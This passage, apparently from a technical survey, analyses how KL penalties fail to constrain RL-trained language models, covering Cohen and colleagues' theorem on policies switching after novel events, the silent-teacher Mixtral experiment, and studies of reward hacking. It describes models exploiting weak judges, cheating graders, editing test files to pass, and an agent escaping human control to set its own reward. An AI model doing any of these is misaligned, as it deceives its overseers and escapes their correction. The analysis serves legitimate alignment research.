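On ordinary text, later measurements mostly agree with the 2024 result. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows 5,000 scores from a Skywork model for each of two partial solutions to a mathematics problem. The upper tails of both sets of scores closely follow a truncated normal distribution. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

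Heavy tails had to be created for this experiment by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10. This kept the ranking of responses but made extreme scores far more influential. As the policy moved away from the reference under a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

Tail estimates need care, though. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of text from four chat models on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw scores appeared to have very heavy tails only because they clustered near the maximum. After conversion to log-odds, which have no maximum, the tails looked light. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds, but considers their conclusion consistent with the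 new results.

The meaning of "heavy tail" also varies between papers. In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a "heavy tail" means that many responses score close to the maximum, which is a different property from the one in the theorems.

If current reward models have light tails, catastrophic Goodhart probably doesn't cause their current failures. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under heavy optimization, which Theorem 4 rules out for light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on utility. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

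### What a bounded reward changes

A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL of 0.01 nats can raise the average reward by at most about 0.07. A pass-or-fail check therefore avoids catastrophic Goodhart, no matter how often it is wrong.

The bound has to be low, however. Every real reward model already has a highest score, because it accepts texts of limited length and so has finitely many possible inputs. In the worked example, capping rewards at 10,000 would still let the policy gain about 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Even a low bound doesn't stop the policy from fully adopting a rare behavior, as the earlier example with a pass-or-fail reward showed.

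Bounding the reward can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose true goal, profit, is heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

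## Why an imitating reference cannot rule out odd actions in new situations

The KL divergence needed to adopt a behavior depends on how probable the behavior is under the reference policy. Reference policies usually learn to imitate human-written text, and an imitator can give some probability to things the writers would never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that this matters most in new situations, where even an excellent imitator has no data on how people behave. They prove that if the reference is an ideal imitator, a policy can obtain almost the highest possible reward after a new event with a one-time increase in KL divergence, the size of which does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved.

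### The demonstrators and their imitation

Let τ be the trusted policy, meaning the behavior of the demonstrators the reference learned to imitate. Cohen and colleagues trust the demonstrators only to avoid the particular outcomes the developers fear.

Imitation training lowers the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over the demonstrators' responses. For a given prompt, this average has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}\big[-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=H(\tau)+\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

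The first part, H(τ), is the entropy of the demonstrators' behavior, which measures how varied that behavior is. It does not depend on the reference, so training can reduce only the second part, KL(τ‖π_ref). The KL penalty later limits KL(π‖π_ref). But a developer who wants the trained policy to behave like the demonstrators needs KL(π‖τ) to be small, and KL(π‖τ) can be infinite even when KL(τ‖π_ref) and KL(π‖π_ref) are both tiny.

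The proof, Proposition 1 in the paper, uses a biased coin. The trusted coin never lands heads. The reference coin lands heads with probability ε/2, for some ε no greater than 1, and the trained policy is an exact copy of the reference. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\log(1-\varepsilon/2)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\infty$$

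If ε is 0.002, the reference coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses and the middle divergence is 0.001 nats. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third without being close to each other.

The infinity comes from the exact zero, but the gap can be large without one. Suppose the demonstrators would take some action once in a trillion responses, and the reference would take it once in 10,000. A policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of at least 27.6 nats from the demonstrators, but its divergence from the reference may be only 9.2 nats.

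More training on demonstrations closes this gap slowly. If the reference gives probability p to something the demonstrators never do, its average loss per demonstration rises by only about p nats. Over a million demonstrations, an error of one in a million adds about 1 nat to the total loss, which is hardly enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero. Probabilities that small depend mostly on how the learner generalizes, so the argument needs a model of the learner.

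### A predictor that keeps every hypothesis

Cohen and colleagues analyze a *Bayesian imitator*, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrators. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability to every possible action after a history H of earlier actions and observations. The imitator, ξ, predicts the next action a with

$$\xi(a\mid H)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid H)\,\nu(a\mid H),\qquad w(\nu\mid H)\propto w(\nu)\,\nu(H)$$

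Here w(ν) is the weight of hypothesis ν before any data, and ν(H) is the probability ν assigned to the actions in the history. Hypotheses that predicted the demonstrators' actions well gain weight.

Suppose the imitator learns from a kettle company's records of staff answering customers' questions until the end of 2029. One hypothesis is that the staff always answer helpfully. Another is that they answer helpfully until 2030 and then send empty replies. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every reply in the records, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change, however many records there are.

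The starting weights therefore decide how much probability the second hypothesis keeps. In *Solomonoff induction*, the idealized method the paper uses, the hypotheses are all the predictors a computer program can express. A program of ℓ bits has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This makes the preference for simple explanations precise. The programs are written in a code where none is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to one. If the rule about 2030 adds 30 bits to the program, the second hypothesis has about a billionth of the first one's weight.

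That is too little to matter much for prediction, and the imitator would almost certainly continue to answer helpfully in 2030. But if the helpful hypothesis has nearly all the weight, a policy could switch to empty replies and incur a KL penalty of at most about 21 nats, even though no member of staff has ever sent an empty reply.

### Twins that switch after a new event

Theorem 1 replaces the empty replies with a policy that pursues reward. The agent has a single lifelong episode, in which trusted humans choose the first k actions and a trained policy chooses the later ones. A utility function U scores the whole history from 0 to 1. The value of a policy is its expected score under ξ's predictions of what the agent will observe, and V\* is the highest achievable value.

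An *event*, E, is a set of histories. The paper's example is the set of histories after which the agent's next action will probably result in an email to the White House. An event is *unprecedented* if it has not happened earlier in the agent's history. When such an event occurs, then for any target v below V\*, there is a policy whose value exceeds v and whose remaining divergence satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\log 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(H)\big)+d$$

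K stands for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The constant d is the length of some fixed code that the construction needs.

The proof begins with a program that searches for a policy π⁺ whose value is above v and then follows it. Every hypothesis ν has a *twin* ν′ that makes the same predictions as ν until E happens and afterwards predicts that the demonstrators will follow π⁺. The twin's program contains the program for ν, a test for whether E has happened, and the search code. This program is at most Δ bits longer than the program for ν, so the twin's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of ν.

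Until E happens, a hypothesis and its twin give identical probabilities to everything in the history, so the ratio of their weights is unchanged when E first occurs. Since the weights of all the original hypotheses add up to one, the weights of all the twins add up to at least 2^−Δ.

From that point on, every twin makes the same prediction, π⁺. For any sequence of future actions y, this gives

$$\xi(y\mid H)\ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^{+}(y\mid H)$$

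The KL bound follows from a general property of mixtures. If a reference gives a policy weight w, then π_ref(y) is at least wπ(y) for every y. The log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is therefore never above log(1/w), and neither is its average, the KL divergence. With w = 2^−Δ, the limit is Δ log 2, or about 0.69Δ nats. (Cohen and colleagues give Δ/log 2 in the 2024 preprint, about 1.44Δ nats. That is also true, but it is about twice as loose as their proof allows.)

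The limit covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, however long that is. As the policy follows π⁺, its own actions become part of the history, and the imitator updates on them as if they were further evidence about the demonstrators. The twins gain weight because they predicted these actions, so the imitator soon assigns high probability to the reward-seeking behavior continuing, and later actions add almost no divergence. Most of the divergence therefore comes at the start, as it did when a policy switched to French, but here this follows from Bayes' rule.

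Cohen and colleagues base the claim that high reward is harmful on earlier work, which found that maximizing an incomplete measure of what people want can lead to very bad outcomes. The theorem itself does not assume this. They consider an agent that could secure the maximum reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If the agent is capable enough to recognize this strategy, the KL constraint has to stop it from getting near-maximal reward. The theorem is much less alarming for a chatbot whose reward depends on one short answer.

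The danger in Theorem 1 arises when an optimizer selects the unlikely actions that the imitator could not exclude. An imitator acting alone, by contrast, would follow the twins only in proportion to their weight. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten human survival.

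### How large the switching cost might be

Nobody knows Δ for a real system. The table uses assumed values to show the scale.

| Assumed Δ | Smallest total weight of the twins | Largest KL cost | Average over 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1 in 10^30 | 69 nats | 0.0007 nats |
| 1,000 bits | 1 in 10^301 | 693 nats | 0.007 nats |
| 10,000 bits | 1 in 10^3010 | 6,931 nats | 0.07 nats |

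Cohen and colleagues describe d as small because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But 1,000 bits is 125 characters of text, and most programmers would need more than that to write these operations in an ordinary language. A language with the operations built in would make d smaller, but the result is relevant only if that language also describes how a real model generalizes.

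The other terms are easier to estimate. A utility function that adds up the rewards has a very short program. K(E) is small for an event with a short description, such as the start of a new year. The third term is there because the search needs a target value at which to stop. The program stores this value multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far.

This product can be hard to write down, but we can choose a v that makes it easy. Suppose the history has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A standard code for whole numbers needs 28 bits for an exponent of that size, and about seven more bits are enough to bring the target within 1% of V\*. The third term then contributes about 35 bits plus a constant.

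These estimates suggest that the theorem is of little use for a single chat response with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, because the constructed policy would probably exceed that budget. The bound is only an upper limit, though, and the true KL divergence could be lower because other programs may predict similar actions and add to the total weight.

An agent that works for months fits the theorem better. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 6,931 nats after about 700,000 tokens, enough for the largest divergence in the table. A constant penalty has a similar problem when rewards keep accumulating. With β = 0.05, a switch that requires 693 nats lowers the objective by about 35 points. If the switch earns one extra point a day, it makes up that loss in five weeks.

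The policy can also match the reference, using none of the KL budget, until a simple new event occurs, and switch then. Cohen and colleagues note that this works whenever the utility function does not require urgent action. A developer who measured the divergence before the event would find none.

### Why more demonstrations help so little

The problem remains with a larger dataset. The imitator becomes more accurate as k grows, but the added data eliminates only particular twins. If the kettle company's staff continue to answer helpfully in January 2030, the hypothesis that they would stop then loses almost all its weight. But a hypothesis that they will stop in 2031 fits the new records just as well as the old ones.

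Longer experience helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in a person's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. Proposition 2 shows that, as time t increases, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even log log log t.

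The proof needs only one kind of event, "the history has now reached length T". Each such event is new when it happens, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some large numbers have short descriptions; 10^100 is easier to specify than most 12-digit numbers. However long the agent has been running, there is always a larger number with a short description, and a 1970 theorem by Zvonkin and Levin gives the growth rate.

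A weaker version of this argument requires no wait, whereas the literal version could require waiting until step 10^100, which no real agent will reach. The code that used 28 bits for a number near one million uses 50 bits for one near a trillion. For a policy that switches at the next step, describing the event therefore takes at most about 22 more bits, or 15 nats, after a trillion steps than after a million. The target in the third term can grow at a similar rate, so multiplying the agent's experience by a million adds perhaps 30 nats to the bound.

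Cohen and colleagues offer self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since they still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison supports the claim that new events keep occurring, but it doesn't show that a car's driving model gives much probability to bizarre behavior in response.

### A stricter divergence than the usual one

The KL in the theorem differs from the one that developers normally measure. An ordinary penalty averages over the prompts, user replies and tool outputs that occur in training. Cohen and colleagues instead take the worst case over everything the agent might observe:

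$$\mathrm{KL}_{\max}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\max_{o}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid o)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o)}$$

Here o is a complete sequence of observations and a is a complete sequence of actions, where each action depends only on what came before it. The divergence measures how much evidence an observer would expect to gain that the policy, rather than the reference, was choosing the actions. The maximum is taken over the observations, so it is the divergence for the sequence expected to give the most evidence.

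An agent could match the reference unless it receives a certain email, after which its behavior diverges by 20 nats. If the email arrives in one in 1,000 episodes, the average divergence is 0.02 nats. The worst-case divergence is 20 nats, and it would still be 20 if the email never arrived during training.

A worst-case budget is therefore generally harder to satisfy, but the policy in Theorem 1 still satisfies it. The mixture inequality limits the log-ratio for every sequence of actions and observations, so it also limits any average of those log-ratios. Replacing the average with a maximum would prevent other ways of exceeding the intended limit, but it would not exclude this policy. A cap on the probability ratio would exclude it only if the cap were below 2^Δ.

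### From the ideal predictor to a neural network

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to account for infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Cohen and colleagues show how to approximate ξ by running programs for longer and longer, and their result about an approximate reference holds in the limit of unlimited computation. They call the algorithm unrealistic and treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if such a predictor cannot exclude odd actions, we should be wary of the same problem as real predictors become more careful.

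The ideal result is least likely to hold in practice where its proof uses short programs that take a very long time to run. The search for π⁺ may fit in a few lines of code, but it considers an enormous number of possible policies, and program length does not measure running time. A neural network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to represent a twin that plans as well as π⁺.

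In the theorem, later actions add little divergence because the twins predict them correctly. If the reference cannot follow the plan, it gives each clever step a low probability, and the divergence can keep growing, as it did in the example of avoiding the letter *e*. A simple strategy such as silence avoids this growth because the reference can recognize and continue it. The argument is therefore stronger for simple exploits than for plans far beyond the reference's own ability.

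Neural networks may still share some of the ideal predictor's preference for simplicity. Cohen and colleagues cite a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalize well because they approximate a bias toward short programs. This is a hypothesis about networks in general, so we can't use it to determine how much probability a given network assigns to a particular odd action.

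Training is another obstacle because rewards cannot directly shape what the policy does after E if E never occurs in the sampled episodes. Theorem 1 instead concerns an agent that can plan for a situation it has never met. Cohen and colleagues write in the published abstract that current systems are too weak to show the theorized failure precisely. Their experiment with the language model Mixtral tests parts of the argument, but not the claim that near-optimal policies are simple.

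The theorem suggests that we should not expect better imitation alone to make the KL penalty safe. An imitator can become more accurate in familiar situations and still be rightly uncertain in new ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a different reference, based on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which describes an imitator that asks the demonstrators for help when it is uncertain.

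### When the reference is too certain

Real imitators can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving almost no probability to unfamiliar actions in unfamiliar states. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies had this problem in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their agents learned from a small set of expert demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty toward an imitation of the expert.

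For each state of the robot, the reference was a normal distribution over actions. A neural network, trained to make the expert's actions as probable as possible, output the distribution's mean, μ₀, and standard deviation, σ₀. A well-calibrated reference would have a small σ₀ near the demonstrations and a larger one elsewhere, where it has less data. But in a task in which a robotic hand opens a door, the variance was fairly small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them.

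Rudner and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the network only for fitting the demonstrations and does not require a sensible variance in states the expert never visited. Across five random seeds, they found that the variance in those states fell consistently as training continued.

The KL penalty is very sensitive to this error. If the trained policy is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence for one action is

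$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the policy's standard deviation is 0.1 and its mean is 0.5 away from the reference's. For a single action, the KL divergence is 1.6 nats if the reference's standard deviation σ₀ is 0.5, 12.5 nats if σ₀ is 0.1, and about 1,297 nats if σ₀ is 0.01.

The gradient that pulls the policy toward the reference contains the factor (a − μ₀)/σ₀², where a is the action and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference's actions. Reducing σ₀ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this factor 100 times larger, and as σ₀ approaches zero, the gradient can grow without limit. The penalty pulled the robot hard toward the reference's mean action even where that action was a poor guess. As a result, learning was slow and unstable, and the policies performed worse than they could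 have.

Setting a minimum variance would prevent the divergence from exploding, but Rudner and colleagues argue that the penalty would still pull the agent toward poor actions. Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than normal ones, reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers fixed it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new state with the stored demonstrations and becomes less certain as the distance grows. With this reference, the agents clearly outperformed the leading methods on several locomotion and robotic-hand tasks.

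This is direct evidence that a learned reference need not be as uncertain as the Bayesian imitator. An overconfident reference can make the KL penalty for odd actions in new situations extremely large. But it also makes the penalty for useful corrections large, and it offers no protection if its most probable action is dangerous.

The remedy also brings back the concern in Theorem 1. A Gaussian process reference is better calibrated, but it can be a weaker constraint because it allows larger departures in states far from the demonstrations. This freedom is useful for a robot learning to open a door, since the expert's data offers no guidance in those states, but it could also allow harmful strategies when a capable agent has a flawed reward.

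We can't transfer the robot result directly to language models. A normal distribution with a tiny variance gives extremely low probability to every action outside a narrow range, but a language model can spread probability over many unrelated tokens. Language models also learn from far more varied data than a few expert demonstrations. They could be overconfident on some new prompts and spread probability too widely on others, so we have to measure the size of the penalty for each kind of behavior.

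### Whether normal behavior extrapolates worse than reward

Some critics of Cohen and colleagues doubt that new situations pose a special problem for imitation. An agent also has to predict reward in them. The critics argue that if it can extrapolate from past rewards to future ones, it can probably also extrapolate from past normal behavior to what would be normal now.

Others reply that a person might reasonably reward an agent for winning a chess game, arriving safely at a destination or curing malaria, even if the agent took some steps that the person never would. On this view, an agent could reach normal goals in many abnormal ways, and a strict imitation constraint would prevent some of the achievements for which people want advanced AI.

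The theorem shows more specifically that even if the imitator extrapolates reward and behavior equally well, the agent uses the two predictions differently. Suppose a strange hypothesis has a weight of one in a billion. If utility lies between 0 and 1, that hypothesis can change the expected utility of a policy by at most about one billionth, because expected utility averages over hypotheses by weight. But if the hypothesis predicts a strange behavior, the agent needs a KL of at most 21 nats to adopt that behavior, because the KL depends on the logarithm of the weight. A hypothesis that is almost irrelevant to expected utility can therefore still keep the KL low enough for the agent to act on it.

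So an imitator can predict normal behavior almost perfectly and still be a weak constraint. To be a strong one, it would need to give abnormal behavior an extremely small probability, which is much harder than identifying the most likely normal action. The critics may still be right about real models, which could give abnormal actions far lower probabilities than the ideal imitator does.

One suggestion is to check whether behavior looks normal at several scales by comparing high-level summaries of the text as well as individual tokens. Applying the same KL budget to the summaries adds no constraint, because the data-processing inequality guarantees that they are within the budget whenever the full responses are. A separate and much tighter limit on the summaries could still help if the reference rarely produces text with the kind of summary that odd behavior would have.

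The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a more hopeful case for limiting changes in action probabilities. In its example, an agent must get someone's grandmother out of a burning building. If training has favored carrying her through the front door, the agent will generally not blow up the building to get her out faster, unless similar strategies have succeeded before. A commenter replied that the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant cheating.

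The whole-episode KL penalizes adopting rare kinds of plan, even when the sentences are natural. The commenter's concern is still reasonable for plans that are not very rare under the reference. For example, changing a test file may be a fairly probable way to make a program pass its tests, even if an explosion is an improbable way to rescue a grandmother.

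## What trained models did with a KL budget

Theorem 1 shows that a policy can reach near-maximal reward for a limited amount of KL, but it doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a language model under a fixed KL budget to see how its behavior would change. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the model learned to say nothing.

### A teacher that stopped talking

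The model played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Both parts used Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a policy trained with PPO produced the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

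This reward seems reasonable for ordinary conversations, since a good teacher probably gets more cheerful replies than a bad one. But an empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and shorter turns fit more rewards into an episode. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and an exchange of two blank lines takes 8. An episode then holds 6 ordinary exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 blank ones, worth 16.

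For each token, the trained network proposed a distribution, a, and chose a fraction, f, of the remaining budget to use. This fraction started at about one sixteenth. The software then mixed the proposal with Mixtral's own distribution, b, and searched for the weight α that gave the chosen divergence:

$$\pi=\alpha a+(1-\alpha)b,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=f\times\text{remaining budget}$$

After sampling a token, the software subtracted the token's log-ratio from the budget. Training lasted 6 million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million.

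Cohen and colleagues ran this experiment three times with a budget of 20 nats and four times with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore describe what happens when the optimizer succeeds, which it did not always do at this scale.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher began sending only empty replies, and the simulated student then did the same. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. Both changes added KL mainly when the teacher switched, as the chain rule predicts for a pattern that the reference can continue once it has started. For the empty replies, most of the KL came from the first few.

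With 10 nats, the teacher could neither make the change of spacing nor guarantee empty replies. It still used almost its entire budget to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the less optimized teacher.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
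| Reference and 10-nat teacher | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference and 20-nat teacher | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points. A language model's judgment is weak evidence about teaching quality, but it's hard to argue that ignoring the student makes a teacher better.

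Cohen and colleagues then trained the teachers for another 3 million steps with the same total budgets but episodes of 512 tokens, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, although the lower average might be expected to make the conversations look more normal. Budgets of 20 nats over 512 tokens and 10 nats over 256 both average about 0.04 nats per token, yet the 20-nat teacher was silent far more reliably.

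### From 10 nats to 1 in 22,000

If a policy always shows a behavior and its divergence from the reference is at most 10 nats, the reference must show that behavior in at least one in e^10, or about 22,000, episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected as training data would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the trained teacher is probably more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral learned from, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

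If they are right, Mixtral gives silence more probability than people do, as an imitating reference was expected to. But this is a judgment of plausibility, because nobody counted silent teachers in the training data, which Mixtral's developers have not published. Mixtral could also have learned the pattern from blank forms and damaged transcripts on the web, in which speakers' names follow one another with no words between them.

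The figure of 22,000 also applies only to a teacher that is silent in every episode, and the 10-nat teacher was not. If it was silent in half of its episodes, the two-class formula gives a divergence of more than 10 nats only if silence occurs in fewer than about one in 1.9 billion human conversations. The 20-nat teacher was much more consistent, but the matching threshold for 20 nats is one in 485 million. Silence may well be that rare among real teachers, but this is a much stronger assumption than one in 22,000.

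The experiment tests only part of the argument behind Theorem 1. Cohen and colleagues consider it evidence that an imitator leaves some probability on simple behaviors its demonstrators would not show, and that reinforcement learning can exploit this. They did not verify that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple. Silence was probably close to the best policy for this reward, but that isn't why it is simple. With a different reward, the best policy might have been complicated and required a larger KL divergence from Mixtral.

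The experiment showed that a KL budget that looks strict per token can be large enough for training to replace ordinary conversation with entirely different behavior. However, Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the teacher's behavior changed without an unprecedented event.

### Penalties against a flawed reward

Most developers use a penalty instead of a hard budget, and the evidence on penalties is older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study of proxy and gold reward models described earlier, ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty at all. They found that the gold score followed a simple curve. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and c₁ and c₂ for constants fitted to the data, it was

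$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(c_1-c_2\log d)$$

The gold-score curve peaks at d = exp(c₁/c₂ − 1) and then declines. Policies trained with a KL penalty stayed on the same curve. A heavier penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much like stopping an unpenalized run at that point. At a given KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score.

On this account, the penalty helps only if it happens to stop the policy near the peak, and a developer without a gold score doesn't know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. Their policies were 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 models, so the finding needed checking on newer models and training methods.

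Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with language models as judges. The gold judge, OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller models to predict those scores, then used their predictions as the reward. When these smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while the gold judge rated their answers lower and lower.

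To test whether a KL penalty would help, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B against the largest of these judges, which has 14 billion parameters, using penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with the gold judge showed that all four policies exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the policy trained with no penalty.

They write that the policies earned high rewards from the training judge when the penalty weight was "larger" than 0.01, but they may have meant "smaller", since a heavier penalty should make high rewards harder to reach. If so, the two heaviest penalties limited the reward that training was maximizing and still didn't protect the quality of the answers. The result comes from one judge and one starting model, and it compares penalty weights, not the divergences that the policies reached.

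The tested weights may have been too small. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, which rescales scores. By Mroueh's formula, when only two scores are possible, this rescaling puts them at least 2 apart. At β = 0.1, a gap of 2 is enough to raise a behavior's probability from one in a million to 99.8%, as in the earlier example of French answers. The judge's scores varied continuously, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even the heaviest penalty in the sweep was mild.

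A heavier KL penalty can stop an exploit, but it can also prevent most of the useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes coding tasks on which a model trained without regularization learned to cheat its grader in 49.8% of cases. Increasing the weight of the KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but the model's accuracy then stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

A weak penalty may delay collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a model rewarded for confidence in its own answers got worse at programming. With β = 0.005, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and was still 13.0% at step 80. Without a penalty, accuracy was 9.3% at step 200. Comparing different steps probably overstates the benefit, but the penalty did slow the growth in confidence that drove the collapse. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which studies models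 searching for loopholes in systems of rules, found that a KL penalty changed the course of training only marginally.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains why no setting of β may be satisfactory. If a checker rewards correct solutions and hacks equally, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference's ratio of hacks to correct solutions. This helps if unpenalized training would have favored the hacks. In one of the paper's settings, however, training without a penalty made hacks rarer. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

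### Amplifying a format the reference already used

In most of these experiments, nobody knows how often the reference produced the behavior that training later made common, or where the reference learned it. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided the second problem by training small models from scratch on public data. The data included general mathematical text and three sets of solved problems with formats that software could recognize. TinyGSM contains short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 marks its code with special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains its solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models on school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

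In almost every mixture of training data, reinforcement learning made one format dominant and suppressed the others. One model with 150 million parameters had been trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its answers followed the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% followed TinyGSM's. Within one pass through the training questions, most of its answers followed the TinyGSM format.

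A format with a 28% share is common enough that full adoption requires only 1.3 nats, compared with 13.8 for a behavior that occurs once in a million responses. The experiment shows how readily training can amplify a minority habit, but not whether training would find a behavior that the reference almost never shows.

Training also doesn't always lead to the more accurate format. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data, the formats started with similar shares and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. But this time the model settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell. A billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets came to use ordinary-language explanations most often, though they had been the least common of its three formats.

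The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this takeover. With a very small penalty, the optimum is practically the reference restricted to correct answers, and correct answers in different formats keep their relative odds. For TinyGSM to go from 28%, against the other format's 62%, to 95% of the two formats' combined share, its answers would have to be correct about 42 times as often as the other format's. A less accurate format should lose share. The takeover must therefore come largely from how the optimizer works, so a calculation of the optimal policy can understate how much real training will change the model.

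The size of the penalty made some difference. In separate runs on a model trained on all three datasets, a KL coefficient of 0.001 led to answers almost entirely in the TinyGSM format, while at 0.01 some answers in ordinary language survived. Accuracy on a single attempt was about the same at both coefficients, but the share of questions the model solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed stable at 0.01 and declined slightly at 0.001. Across the mixtures, removing the penalty gave similar performance to a coefficient of 0.001.

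These coefficients are small compared with the reward. A correct answer is worth 1 point, while adopting a format that starts at 28% lowers the objective by about 0.001 points at the smaller coefficient and 0.013 at the larger one, ignoring the rescaling of rewards during training. Under GRPO, the model converged on one format even at a coefficient of 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because their GRPO code applies the penalty in the loss, while their PPO code applies it in the reward.

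Amplification can also be benign. *Select and Improve* (2026) studies models that know two ways of reasoning, each suited to a different kind of problem. Reinforcement learning taught them to match the method to the problem. When 90% of the training problems favored one method, that method appeared in about 90% of the responses. It became more common mainly because the models had learned when to use it, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

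### Natural sentences and unfamiliar plans

These results help with the disagreement over whether a KL penalty constrains plans or only sentences. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, which presented the hopeful side first, traces reinforcement learning algorithms from the 1990s to GRPO and finds that newer ones increasingly limit how much an update can change the probabilities of actions. The post concedes that limiting changes in outcomes would be better, and that making a bizarre strategy less likely does not rule it out.

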